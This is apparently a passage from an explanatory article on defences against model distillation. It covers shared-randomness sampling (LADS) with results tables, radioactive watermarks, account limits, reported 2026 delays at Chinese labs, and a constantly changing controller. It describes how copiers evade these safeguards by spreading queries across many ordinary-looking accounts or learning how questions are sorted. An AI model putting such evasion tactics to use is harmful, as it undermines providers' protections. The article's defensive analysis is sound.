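The company sorts questions into topics and counts how many times each account has asked about each topic. The topic and the count determine the random numbers. A single account never gets the same numbers twice, so its answers are as varied and accurate as usual. But if 50 accounts each ask the same question for the first time, all 50 get the same answer.

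This hurts a copier who spreads questions over many accounts to avoid notice. Suppose 50 accounts send the same 20 questions. The copier pays for 1,000 answers but gets only 20 different ones. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so it is about seven times larger than with 1,000 independent answers. The shared randomness matters less when the accounts ask different questions. By the researchers' formula, the defence works best when the copier covers far fewer topics than it has accounts.

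The teacher in the language experiments was a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. The last column shows how much of the usual benefit of distillation the students kept.

| Student | Test | Before training | Ordinary answers | LADS answers | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | School word problems | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | School word problems | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
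| Llama-3.1-8B | Harder mathematics | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Harder mathematics | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Programming | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

So the students still kept more than half of what they would have gained, even though the experiment suited the defence because the copier asked every question in ten different wordings, which gave LADS plenty of near-duplicates. A copier who asked ten different questions instead would probably lose less.

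In a separate test on images, the defence was highly effective when all the randomness was shared and the company sorted every request correctly. When 70 per cent of the randomness was shared and 70 per cent of requests were sorted correctly, a standard measure of the student's error rose only from 8.5 to 9.2. Diao and colleagues also acknowledge that a copier who worked out how the company sorts questions could avoid much of the effect. The main drawback is that honest people with many accounts, such as academics running large evaluations, would get less varied answers.

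### Marks that show up later

Some companies may settle for proving afterwards that a rival copied their model. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that only someone with a secret key can detect. Diao and colleagues describe earlier research that found these patterns are "radioactive", meaning that a student model trained on marked text picks up traces of the pattern, even if only a small part of its training data was marked.

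In one common design, the key divides the vocabulary in half at every step, and the teacher slightly favours one half. A model with no connection to the teacher would pick from the favoured half about 50 per cent of the time. Suppose a suspected student does so 52 per cent of the time over 10,000 tokens, which is 200 more favoured tokens than expected. Chance alone would produce an excess this large only about once in 30,000 tests. A longer sample could reveal a much weaker preference.

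Most marks change the wording a little, so they have a small downside for honest users. They don't prevent distillation, and Javaheri and colleagues warn that subtle patterns in text are often fragile. Marks are most useful against a company that sells its model openly and has customers, investors or a court to worry about. Anyone can test Kimi K3 for them, for instance, because its weights are public. A terrorist group running a fork of Goertzel's network in private would not let anyone test it.

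### Limits on accounts

Companies also cap each customer's usage, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts that break the rules. These measures are cheap, and most customers never notice them, but a copier can make each account look ordinary. In the campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June, each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day. A cap low enough to prevent such copying would also keep many programmers from doing their work.

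A company therefore has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together. Javaheri and colleagues think that existing systems mostly do this after the copier has collected the data. They consider faster detection important, because a single question rarely identifies a copier. For example, a mathematician and a rival company might both ask for the same proof.

Sceptics can reasonably expect an arms race. Each new test for suspicious behaviour gives copiers a reason to behave differently, and the company cannot keep tightening the rules without flagging more honest customers. Libon and colleagues note that such arms races have happened repeatedly in related fields. For example, tools meant to stop AI from imitating artists' pictures worked in their first tests but failed against people who adapted to them.

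Account limits also don't stop a copier from using conversations that other people have saved, like the ChatGPT conversations that Gudibande and colleagues found online. A business that resells access to a model may hold millions of the model's replies. Watermarks and altered wording would remain in those records, but the model's owner can't limit access to text it has already sent. Such records are less useful to a copier than answers to its own questions, because it can't choose the topics and the full reasoning is usually missing.

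### The delays of November 2026

Some evidence suggests that defences are now slowing copiers down. On 26 November, Reuters reported that the Chinese company Z.ai was behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion weights that it had planned to release that month. Two unnamed people described the delay, and one attributed it partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

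The same story covered a separate problem, new American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is unlikely to explain most of the delay to a model already due that month, though Z.ai may have been preparing for it. The source expected the rule to cause a further delay, perhaps into 2027. Moonshot's warning that the gap between its major releases could double to a year was also about losing its overseas computing power, not access to American models.

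Safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's work, according to a person familiar with the company. Constantin reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) that Moonshot responded by turning to models from Google and Meta. If that is right, OpenAI and Anthropic made their own models harder to copy, but Moonshot could still learn from other companies' models.

All this comes from a few anonymous sources, and a company that is late with a product may want to blame its rivals. The report also doesn't identify which safeguards worked. Still, it is the best evidence so far that defences can delay a large and determined copier. Z.ai still released a model that week, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models about three to four times its size.

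### A controller that keeps changing

Goertzel hopes to delay copiers indefinitely. His controller would reveal only narrow decisions, such as which machine should receive a question, and would keep changing so that any imitation would soon be out of date.

Changes in the right answers protect a model only if they happen quickly compared with the time a copier needs to retrain. Suppose 5 per cent of the right answers change every day and the copier needs 14 days to collect answers and train a student. Only about 49 per cent of what the student learned will still be right when it is ready. If the copier needs only two days, the figure is 90 per cent. If instead 1 per cent of right answers go out of date each month, a year-old student will still be right about 89 per cent of the time, so the copier can wait to retrain.

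Changing the controller, however often, protects against imitation only if the change affects which choices are right. If the controller switches between equally good methods, such as from checking mouse studies first to checking a gene database first, an old imitation will disagree with it more often but solve just as many problems.

As with the two networks of hospitals, change protects live information better than it protects lasting skills, and most of the abilities that worry Goertzel are closer to skills. Programming libraries change every month, but a model that could find a subtle bug last year can still find one today.

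Narrow outputs look more promising, because a choice between 1,000 machines gives a student model a single target worth at most about 10 bits, whereas a written solution gives it something to learn from at every token. Hiding these choices would also inconvenience honest users very little. Someone who asks for a proof needs to see the steps, but someone who asks about ageing in flies doesn't need to know which machine looked up the genes.

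However, the people who run the machines would see some of the decisions. If the network made a million decisions a day and each member saw those sent to its own machines, a group with 1 per cent of the machines would collect 10,000 a day. In 80 days it would have 800,000, the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. Each decision would be far less informative than a page of R1's reasoning, and the group might not know what information the controller had relied on. But if the group could check which chains of reasoning succeeded, it could use the decisions as a starting point and improve its own controller by reinforcement learning.

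### Who decides what outsiders can see

All of these defences work by controlling who can ask questions and what they see, so none depends on how a network stores its knowledge. A company with its whole model on one server can summarise the reasoning, choose the tokens, control the random numbers and close accounts. It could also keep outputs narrow by running a controller on a guarded machine and never showing the controller's decisions to anyone. Secret sharing would let Goertzel's network hide the controller from its own members as well, but a company with trustworthy staff has less need for this.

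Spreading control over many owners could make that harder. LADS needs a reliable count of every account's questions, and account limits need a way to detect when 20 new members are really one person. A company can demand payment details, compare records across its whole service and ban anyone it chooses. An open network would have to get its members to agree on such checks and then enforce them on machines it doesn't own, including the copier's.
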